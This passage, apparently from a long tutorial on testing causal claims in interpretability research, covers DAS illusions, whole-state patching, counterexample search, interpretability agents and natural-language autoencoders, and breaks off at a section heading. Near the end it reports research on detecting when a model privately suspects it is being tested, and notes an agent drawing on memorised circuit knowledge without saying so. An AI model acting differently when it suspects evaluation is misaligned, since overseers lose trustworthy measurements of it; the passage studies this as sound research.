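Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. That seems fair for their small networks, but the result also shows that DAS has more to exploit in a larger space.

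### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can produce exactly the predicted output by such a route. Their example network has three hidden units and copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

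A base of 1 and a source of 5 have hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Interchanging the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output remains 1. Interchanging the second changes nothing, since it is zero in both states. But an interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two states differ in the disconnected first unit, and the interchange carries part of that difference into the dormant second unit. The output is the same as after interchanging the third unit, although the third unit still holds the base's value.

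Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names.

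The correct answer is "Mary" for both prompts, so *T* is close to zero and can't serve as the unit. The table instead gives the share of the base's logit difference that each interchange removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What the interchange replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
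| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state cannot affect anything later. Most of the trained direction's effect depended on a component in those dimensions. Replacing the entire MLP state slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant later heads made little difference.

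The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so the MLP direction's effect wasn't just a result of overfitting to its training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking its directions by other means, such as tracing which heads write to them.

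### Illusion or latent structure

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the test with the disconnected part removed also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that this remainder moves the output only to 1.8 when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

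That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. When the remainder is scaled to unit length, as interchanges normally require, it moves the output to 5. But the "illusory" direction then has the same remainder and also gives 5, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network, though not for quite the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

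The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions. Wu and colleagues raise a different objection here, that finding a direction that flips 4% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right looks like a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one that shifts the logits by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues' case seems stronger on this point, since interchange intervention accuracy counts only flips.

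They also ran a factual-recall experiment in which DAS changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower. This experiment is easier to criticise because they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, this shows only that some direction can make the model give the source prompt's answer.

Neither side believes that this MLP normally passes on name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too got about 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They say that well-supported cases of the effect would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network can do even if it doesn't do it on these inputs. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead have two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect persists with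 random weights and the cancellation would have to happen in so many layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. An effect that appears only after an edit doesn't show that the network *uses* the variable, but someone who wants to know what an edit could make the model do has good reason to study the dormant pathway. It is harder to settle whether an explanation should give special status to the boundaries between components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. If it shouldn't, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes, as in the toy network.

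The two sides also disagree less than they did. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and signed the reply, co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024). That version adds that the effect appears to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS is limited to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps if they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task.

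The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer. It also assumes that every output can be reached from some hidden state at every layer, that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables, and that the network solves the task.

The result relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from that state and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map back can send each new combination of coordinates to a hidden state that gives the predicted output, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

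The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that the matching works for them in practice too. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the task with two names. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step from the start.

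One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. This makes the linear results look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. The restriction also assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is often part of what a researcher wants to test. And linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves.

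Another safeguard is to test on names that weren't in the training set. The nonlinear map had low accuracy on this test. But a linear direction can generalise to new names and still work through a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction did.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In the name-order table, patching one direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), which seems odd because it copies less of the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens and how much of it comes from the training objective. They compare every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect, *G*, shows what the network itself passes on from that site.

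Let Δ = *h*<sub>s</sub> − *h* be the difference between the source and base states, and let *w* be the gradient of the output, which gives how much the output changes per unit of movement along each axis. An interchange along a unit direction *d* moves the state by *d*·Δ along *d*, and each unit of that movement changes the output by *w*·*d*. To first order, which means treating the output as a straight-line function of the state over this distance, the effect is

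$$e(d) \approx (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta), \qquad \sum_j e(d_j) \approx w\cdot\Delta \approx G$$

where the sum covers a full set of perpendicular directions. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts, taken together, move the output the other way.

A two-dimensional case shows that this needn't involve a second mechanism. Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both, so *w* = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does the direction (1, 0), along which the state actually changes. The direction halfway between Δ and *w* is (0.924, 0.383), and its effect is

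$$(0.924 + 0.383)\times 0.924 = 1.207$$

The direction perpendicular to the halfway direction has an effect of −0.207, and the two directions' effects add up to 1. An interchange along the halfway direction moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). Changing the input never causes movement in the second coordinate, and the perpendicular direction would cancel it. The halfway direction has the larger effect because that cancellation is left out, so it hasn't isolated the variable any better than (1, 0) does.

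If *w* is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes. Patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest form of the dormant-pathway illusion, with the first coordinate disconnected from the output and the second dormant.

For a single pair, the largest effect one direction can have is

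$$e_{\max} \approx \tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

so it exceeds *G* unless *w* and Δ point the same way. If they are at an angle θ below 90°, it is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times *G*. At 45° this is the 1.207 above, and at 80° it is about 3.4.

### What the objective selects

Whether training ends up at such a direction depends on the objective. Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the source's answer rises, and reaches zero only when that probability is 1. Copying the source's state normally leaves the probability below 1, so until the loss flattens out, training pushes towards directions with a larger effect. A squared error between the learned effect and *T* doesn't do this, because it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. The difference between class averages is calculated without using the effect at all. If all pairs change the state along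 one line, this difference has the same first-order effect as the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained single directions at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. The model's output depends only on the readout, so *G* equals *T* exactly. When they trained with cross-entropy, the learned effect was significantly above *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times *T*. When they trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that targeted *T*, the learned effect was a median of 3.0% away from *T*. The network, data and starting directions were the same, so the difference must come from the objective.

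The gradient and the average change of state were usually almost perpendicular, with a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. This angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect to within a median of 2.1–5.6% per model. The first-order account was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B because that model limits its final logits with a curved function. In another exception to the general pattern, cross-entropy did not exceed *T* on some tasks involving words such as "ever".

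Another possible explanation is that the source and base differ in more than grammatical number. In the agreement pairs of CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, the noun often changes too, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the new noun itself favoured the base's verb, copying the whole state would understate the effect of number, and a direction that carried only number could rightly have a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with pairs that differ only in number. Cross-entropy still exceeded *T* in all 84 combinations of task and model, with medians of 1.20–2.14 *T*. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 *T*.

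Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than *G* at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested in six small models, by a median of 0.14 *T*. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another region was patched too. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 0.04 *T*.

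A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the edited position, even where whole-state patching leaves attention unchanged. When the researchers fixed all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run, 58% of the learned direction's excess effect disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The choice of target also mattered here. Training a direction with a squared error toward *T* still produced an excess, since most single sites pass on only part of *T*. Training toward the site's own *G* gave an effect close to *G*. The difference between class averages, which needs no training, also had an effect close to *G*. But the direction halfway between that difference and the average gradient, also untrained, had 2.11 times the summed effect of whole-state patching. The excess therefore comes from the direction, and training matters because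 it selects such directions.

Ranking methods by effect size favours DAS, the only one trained to make the effect large. In CausalGym, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this advantage, because once whole-state patching flips every answer, a larger effect can't raise the score.

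### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for reporting a learned effect *e*:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. They use *G*\*, which is either the effect of the site alone or what it adds when copied together with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. Report *e*/*G*\*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
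3. If *G*\* is not clearly above zero but *e* is, don't treat *e* as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also measure *e* with the later attention weights held fixed. All this takes at most five edited runs per test pair at each site.

Their main example is a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Source and base differ in the adjective and the verb, and the output is the model's preference between "terrible" and "great". All effects are fractions of *T*, averaged over 100 test pairs:

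| Site | DAS effect *e* | Whole state *G*\* | *e*/*G*\* | *e* with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |

Judged by *e* alone, "cherished" at layer 10 is a much more important site than "sweet" at layer 8. Whole-state patching reverses this ranking, with the network passing on about half of *T* through "sweet" and a tenth through "cherished". The learned effect at "cherished" depends almost entirely on changes in attention, and it also varies with the order of the pair. In one training run, the direction at "cherished" moved the output by only 0.03 *T* on the half of the pairs with a positive source, so nearly all of the average came from the other half.

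The same comparison applies to the number claim. Suppose a trained direction at layer 8 moves the verb preference by 0.7 of *T*, while copying the whole state there moves it by 0.3 of *T*. The claim predicted an effect of at least half of *T*, so it would pass if we looked only at the trained direction. But the network itself passes only 0.3 of *T* through that site, so the result doesn't support the claim as stated.

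Whole-state patching has limits as a reference. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz copy only the last token of a region and add at most one other region, so they can miss an effect that needs several positions at once. A learned effect below *G*\* is no evidence against the direction, because *G*\* may include what the site does together with another region. They also measured interchanges, so their numbers don't apply to steering or erasure.

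More basically, the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable. In the three-unit network, patching the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and the check finds no excess. Conversely, the residual-stream direction for name order has a larger effect than the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence for it, including a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant attention heads are most sensitive. A direction just before the verb could also match whole-state patching perfectly while encoding the form of the coming verb rather than the subject's number.

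## Searching for inputs and settings where the claim fails

Suppose the number claim has passed its controls. The interchange along *b* has a clearly larger effect than its matched null, and its effect is no larger than that of whole-state patching. But the evidence comes from prompts much like the ones that produced *b*. The researcher can now try to refute the claim by testing its unchecked predictions, starting with those that would probably fail if the claim were false.

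### Ranking what the claim implies

The first step is to list what the claim implies beyond its original data. The number claim implies results for new sentence frames, subjects whose number doesn't show in the noun, words other than verbs, and edits of other strengths. The second step is to estimate how likely each predicted result is under the rival hypotheses. The guesses below treat two rivals from earlier as equally likely: that *b* carries the nearest noun's number, and that it carries the form of the coming verb.

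| Predicted result of the interchange | If *b* carries subject number | If nearest noun | If coming verb | Average over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The author near the guards blamed": "himself" changes to "themselves" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Source "The key and the cabinet": the verb becomes "are" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| "The key that the guards carry": the verb follows the source's subject | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
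| Coordinates between singular and plural give intermediate preferences | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New nouns in the old frames: the verb follows the source | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The test in the first row should come first. Its source is "The authors near the guards blamed", and the interchange is at "blamed". Both prompts have the same nearest noun, and the model has no verb form left to choose, so neither rival predicts much change. Success would multiply the odds in favour of the number claim by 0.60/0.15 = 4, and failure would multiply them by 0.40/0.85 ≈ 0.47. Testing new nouns wouldn't change the odds, but would be informative if the researcher suspected that *b* worked only for the nouns used to fit it.

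The claim could still be true after a failure on "blamed", because it covers only verbs and the model might use another direction for pronouns. A failure on "The key that the guards carry" would be stronger evidence against it. It helps to mark which predictions follow strictly from the claim and which extend it.

If a direction represents a general willingness to take risks, steering along it should change both what a model reports about itself and what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same edit at the same strength to four open models during questionnaires and during risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed self-reports were largely separate from those that changed behavior. Someone who had tested only the questionnaires could easily have concluded that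 a direction represented a general willingness to take risks when it mainly affected self-reports.

A long search will produce some failures by chance even if the claim is true, just as trying many sites produces some successes by chance. The researcher should therefore check whether each failure recurs on new prompts of the same kind, and report how many tests the search included.

### Supposed reasoning features

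In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) challenged a class of claims in this way. Earlier researchers had compared worked-out reasoning with other text and called the sparse autoencoder features that were more active on the reasoning "reasoning features". But worked-out reasoning contains many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responded only to those words would pass the same comparison.

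They argue on theoretical grounds that a sparse autoencoder tends to select such cues. Suppose a hidden state has a coordinate of 2 along a direction for "wait", and the rest of what distinguishes reasoning also has a length of 2 but is spread over 100 directions, so that each of those coordinates is typically about 0.2. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. With a shrinkage of 0.5, the "wait" coordinate becomes 1.5, while only about one in a hundred of the others remains nonzero. The model may therefore represent much more about reasoning than the feature retains.

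Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This should have had little effect if a feature tracked reasoning, but between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

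That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature is classified using whichever way of inserting words worked best. The share of features with a large effect, at least 0.8 standard deviations, was between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations for the main models. Shallow cues clearly affect most of these features, but it would be too strong to say they explain the features with weaker effects.

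Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted words. Given the words most associated with a feature and some texts that activated it, Gemini proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, as well as paraphrases of real reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

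Ma and colleagues examined 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is strong evidence against the way researchers had selected these features, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists, since Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. A few counterexamples also show only that a feature can fail, and perhaps a very good feature could fail three times in ten rounds. Running the procedure on a feature with a known meaning, planted in a small model, would show whether any feature can pass.

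Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the three top features from one layer, adding twice each feature's largest natural value. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. In the abstract, they call the changes "minimal", but a fall of 24 percentage points is large. However, an edit this large could reduce accuracy along almost any direction, so these results don't show whether the model uses the features to reason.

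The same attack can be used on the number claim. The researcher asks another model to write prompts with a singular subject and as many signs of plurality as possible, such as "The list of all these many cats", then checks whether the coordinate along *b* stays near its singular value. The prompt-writing model can use the results to write new prompts. The researcher then runs an intervention test on the prompts that come closest to breaking the claim.

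### One direction at four strengths

Varying the strength of an intervention can also reveal where the claim fails. Many researchers assume that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept. In a 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic called this "intensity as scaling". He called the related idea, that adding two directions combines their concepts, "composition as addition".

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector *v* and four strengths so that adding *v* at each strength steered a language model towards a different task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one.

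Nonlinear layers make this possible. Suppose two later units respond to the coordinate λ along *b* as follows:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 1-|\lambda-6|), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ 1-|\lambda-10|)$$

Suppose a singular state has a coordinate of 2. Adding 4*b* activates only the first unit, and adding 8*b* activates only the second. If the first unit makes "are" more likely and the second makes French more likely, doubling the addition from 4*b* to 8*b* promotes French instead of strengthening the preference for a plural verb. Combining two changes can also produce an effect that neither produces alone. For example, a unit that computes max(0, λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> − 1.5) outputs 0 when one coordinate is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1.

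Hewitt's result refutes the general rule that a direction stands for one concept at every strength. It doesn't refute the claim that *b* carries number between the natural coordinates of 2 and 6, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The result also doesn't show how common the problem is, because the training was designed to find vectors with exactly this behaviour.

An obvious objection is that such vectors are unnatural and that differences between class averages would behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. Measuring how far edited states lie from real ones gives a partial definition. With that definition, the objection would defend a claim about coordinates that prompts actually produce, but not most claims about strong steering.

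For the number claim, the researcher should therefore set the coordinate to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in turn and read the model's whole output each time. The logit difference between "is" and "are" doesn't show whether the model has switched to French.

A smooth response to strength is still weak evidence. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) pushed states at a few selected sites at ten strengths. Zhang also tested the opposite push, which should move the output from the target prompt back towards the source. An intervention passed this reversal test if the output ended at least twice as far from the target as from the source. In experiments on refusing requests, all 48 strength curves rose with every increase in strength, but none of the interventions passed the reversal test.

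### Freezing the intervention

A claim can also fail when the researcher applies the whole intervention to new data. This test is harder than it sounds, because some ways of "reusing" an intervention involve fitting it again.

Zhang selected sites in Qwen3-4B where interventions could change its answers to multiple-choice questions, then tested two ways of reusing those sites on new questions. The first test kept the sites but took new directions from the new data and used the answers wanted on the new questions to fit new coefficients, which set how strongly to intervene at each site. Recovery, where 1 means reaching the target, was 0.992 on humanities questions and 0.987 on science and mathematics questions. The second test kept the original sites, directions, coefficients and overall strength, and recovery fell to 0.021 and 0.024, respectively.

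The fitting used the answers that the intervention was meant to produce, so the figures near 0.99 are not predictions. Suppose one site's coefficient was 0.5 on the old data but the best fit to the new data is −1.5. Refitting would give −1.5 and an excellent recovery, even though the old intervention would have pushed the wrong way. In a related test with directions averaged over the training pairs, the intervention did push the wrong way about half the time on science and mathematics questions. For each way of selecting sites, the response rose strongly with intervention strength in four of eight runs and fell strongly in the other four.

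The failure of the frozen pushes refutes the claim that these particular pushes make the model choose the desired answer, but it doesn't prove that the sites are irrelevant. Each pair of prompts swapped the correct option with a randomly chosen wrong one, so different questions needed different changes, and perhaps no fixed push could have produced them all. In an interchange, by contrast, the size of the edit comes from each new source. For the number claim, freezing means keeping *b*, the layer and the rule for choosing the token fixed, while still taking the coordinates from the new prompts.

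Frozen interventions did better in a sentiment task with GPT-2 Small. Two methods of selecting sites had average recoveries of about 0.94 over eight runs, but individual runs varied widely (the standard deviation was about 0.53). Zhang also calculated recovery from the average output over all prompts, which can be close to the target even if half the prompts overshoot and half fall short. When prompts were scored individually, no run met Zhang's criterion for reaching the target, and none passed the reversal test.

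### Separating the inputs where a claim holds

Once the search has found failures, the researcher may want to know whether they have something in common. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a method for this, in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a site or subspace that seems to carry the variable.
3. Interchange it between every pair of inputs. Connect two inputs if the output matches the claim's prediction in *both* orders, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
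4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to this group, and test the interchange on them.

The last step matters because some groups form by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each pair among 100 inputs was connected, there would be about 28 groups of nine, on average, in which every pair was connected. The claim would seem to hold perfectly within each group.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". A subspace that supposedly carried the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. The method separated inputs where "*A* and *B*" was false from those where it was true. When it is false, the answer is *C*, so a subspace that carried only *C* would pass as carrying the answer. They used the failures to improve the hypothesis by adding "*A* and *B*" as a new variable and finding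 where the model computed it. They repeated the procedure until they had the full formula.

They also returned to the lists of names and objects from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who had found that position explains the model's answer at the ends of the list but not in the middle. With ten items, only 24% of pairs were connected, and the method found the same boundary without anyone inspecting the positions by hand. A simple rule, to trust the claim for the first three items and the last, was 90% accurate on new inputs. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features was 98% accurate. The simple rule may still be more useful, since a reader can understand it and apply it without access to the model's hidden states.

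A third example shows that high accuracy within a group of inputs can be misleading. A trained subspace in Llama-3.1-8B was meant to represent the language spoken in a city, but its accuracy on new inputs was only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found two groups of cities, one mostly English-speaking and the other Spanish-speaking, within which accuracy was about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would score just as well. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

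Narrowing a claim seems legitimate when the new boundary can be stated without knowing the intervention's result and the narrower claim passes on fresh inputs. Those inputs should include pairs on which the variable changes and pairs on which the rivals disagree. Suppose *b* works with prepositional phrases but fails with relative clauses. Limiting the claim to subjects followed by at most one prepositional phrase would be reasonable, because "The key to the cabinets" remains in the test. It would not be reasonable to exclude every prompt with a second noun, since the nearest noun would then always be the subject and the test could not distinguish between them.

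Researchers should also report the narrower claim's coverage, meaning the share of prompts it applies to, because 98% accuracy on 40% of the prompts is a weaker result than 98% accuracy on all of them. A researcher who has to redraw the boundary after every new test should consider whether to give up the claim.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

AI agents can do much of this searching. They write prompts, run interventions and revise hypotheses far faster than a person, so it matters how reliable their conclusions are.

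Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. For each attention head or MLP, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and repeated the process, averaging 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but so did the explanations from a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

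Using published explanations as the standard has several problems. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, it listed the heads and their functions without running any experiment, though it hadn't mentioned this knowledge during the analysis. The published labels were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

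To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success, though its steady accuracy at lower shares could reflect either memory or an ability to reach the right answer from noisy results.

They also propose an evaluation that doesn't require a published answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, as an agent claims, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, they scored how well groupings of heads matched the effects of these exchanges, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published grouping scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28 and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average. This tests whether the heads belong together,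 but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

Memory is less of a problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers built from short programs, so the function of each of their 163 components was known. Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. It moves on if it judges that the test supports the hypothesis, and tries again otherwise.

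With four language models, the agent chose the right one of five functional labels for 67% to 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 44%. Its descriptions of what each component did scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, and it identified the whole circuit's task in 25% to 83% of cases. The better models usually started from reasonable hypotheses but more often failed when testing them, because they wrote incomplete plans, produced code that didn't run or left hypotheses unresolved. Newer models may well do better, particularly at writing the code.

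The agent chooses the test, judges the result and can keep proposing hypotheses until one passes. Better code won't fix this weakness, because it is in the loop itself. A hypothesis that passes therefore needs a final test on new prompts, and the researcher should set the prediction, matched null and threshold before running it.

### Explanations in plain language

Some methods describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences instead of naming a variable it represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents one such method. One language model turns a hidden state into a text, and another turns the text back into a hidden state. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction close to the original. This objective doesn't directly reward true statements,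 and the texts contain some false ones, such as quotations that never appeared in the prompt. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

The method makes an intervention easy to construct. The researchers edit the text, turn both versions into hidden states, and steer with the difference Δ:

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

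They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of the state at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. At a high enough steering strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. They point out that the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the original state contained a plan.

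Their second test deals with this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, so that even numbers were penalized, and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit didn't name an odd number, so the steering is much less likely to have worked by simply boosting certain words. But a random vector is a weak control, and a vector from an equally large edit to an unrelated phrase in the same explanation would be a better one.

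The researchers checked other explanations without intervening on the hidden state they described. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that its training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is a good example of testing an unlikely implication, because there would have been little reason to expect that mistake in the data if the explanations had been meaningless.

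The evidence is less direct for their claim that the method detects when a model privately suspects a test. They compared test transcripts with ordinary use, rewrote tests to be more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being tested. Mentions of testing in the explanations rose and fell as predicted. But nobody can observe the suspicion, and a description of a test-like text might mention testing whether or not the model suspects anything. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. An intervention could help separate the topic from the suspicion. Researchers could change "this is a test" to "this is a real user" in the explanation, predict which of the model's actions should change, and then steer the model with the difference.

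## Deciding that the variable explains too little

A researcher whose claim keeps failing can always try another layer, fit another direction or narrow the claim again. Without a stopping rule, no result would count against the variable. The rule must also specify which assumption to give up after a failed test. If an interchange along *b* fails, *b* may be the wrong direction, layer 8 may be the wrong site, the encoding there may be nonlinear, or the subject's number may matter less than expected.

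### Reasons to stop, from cheapest to most expensive

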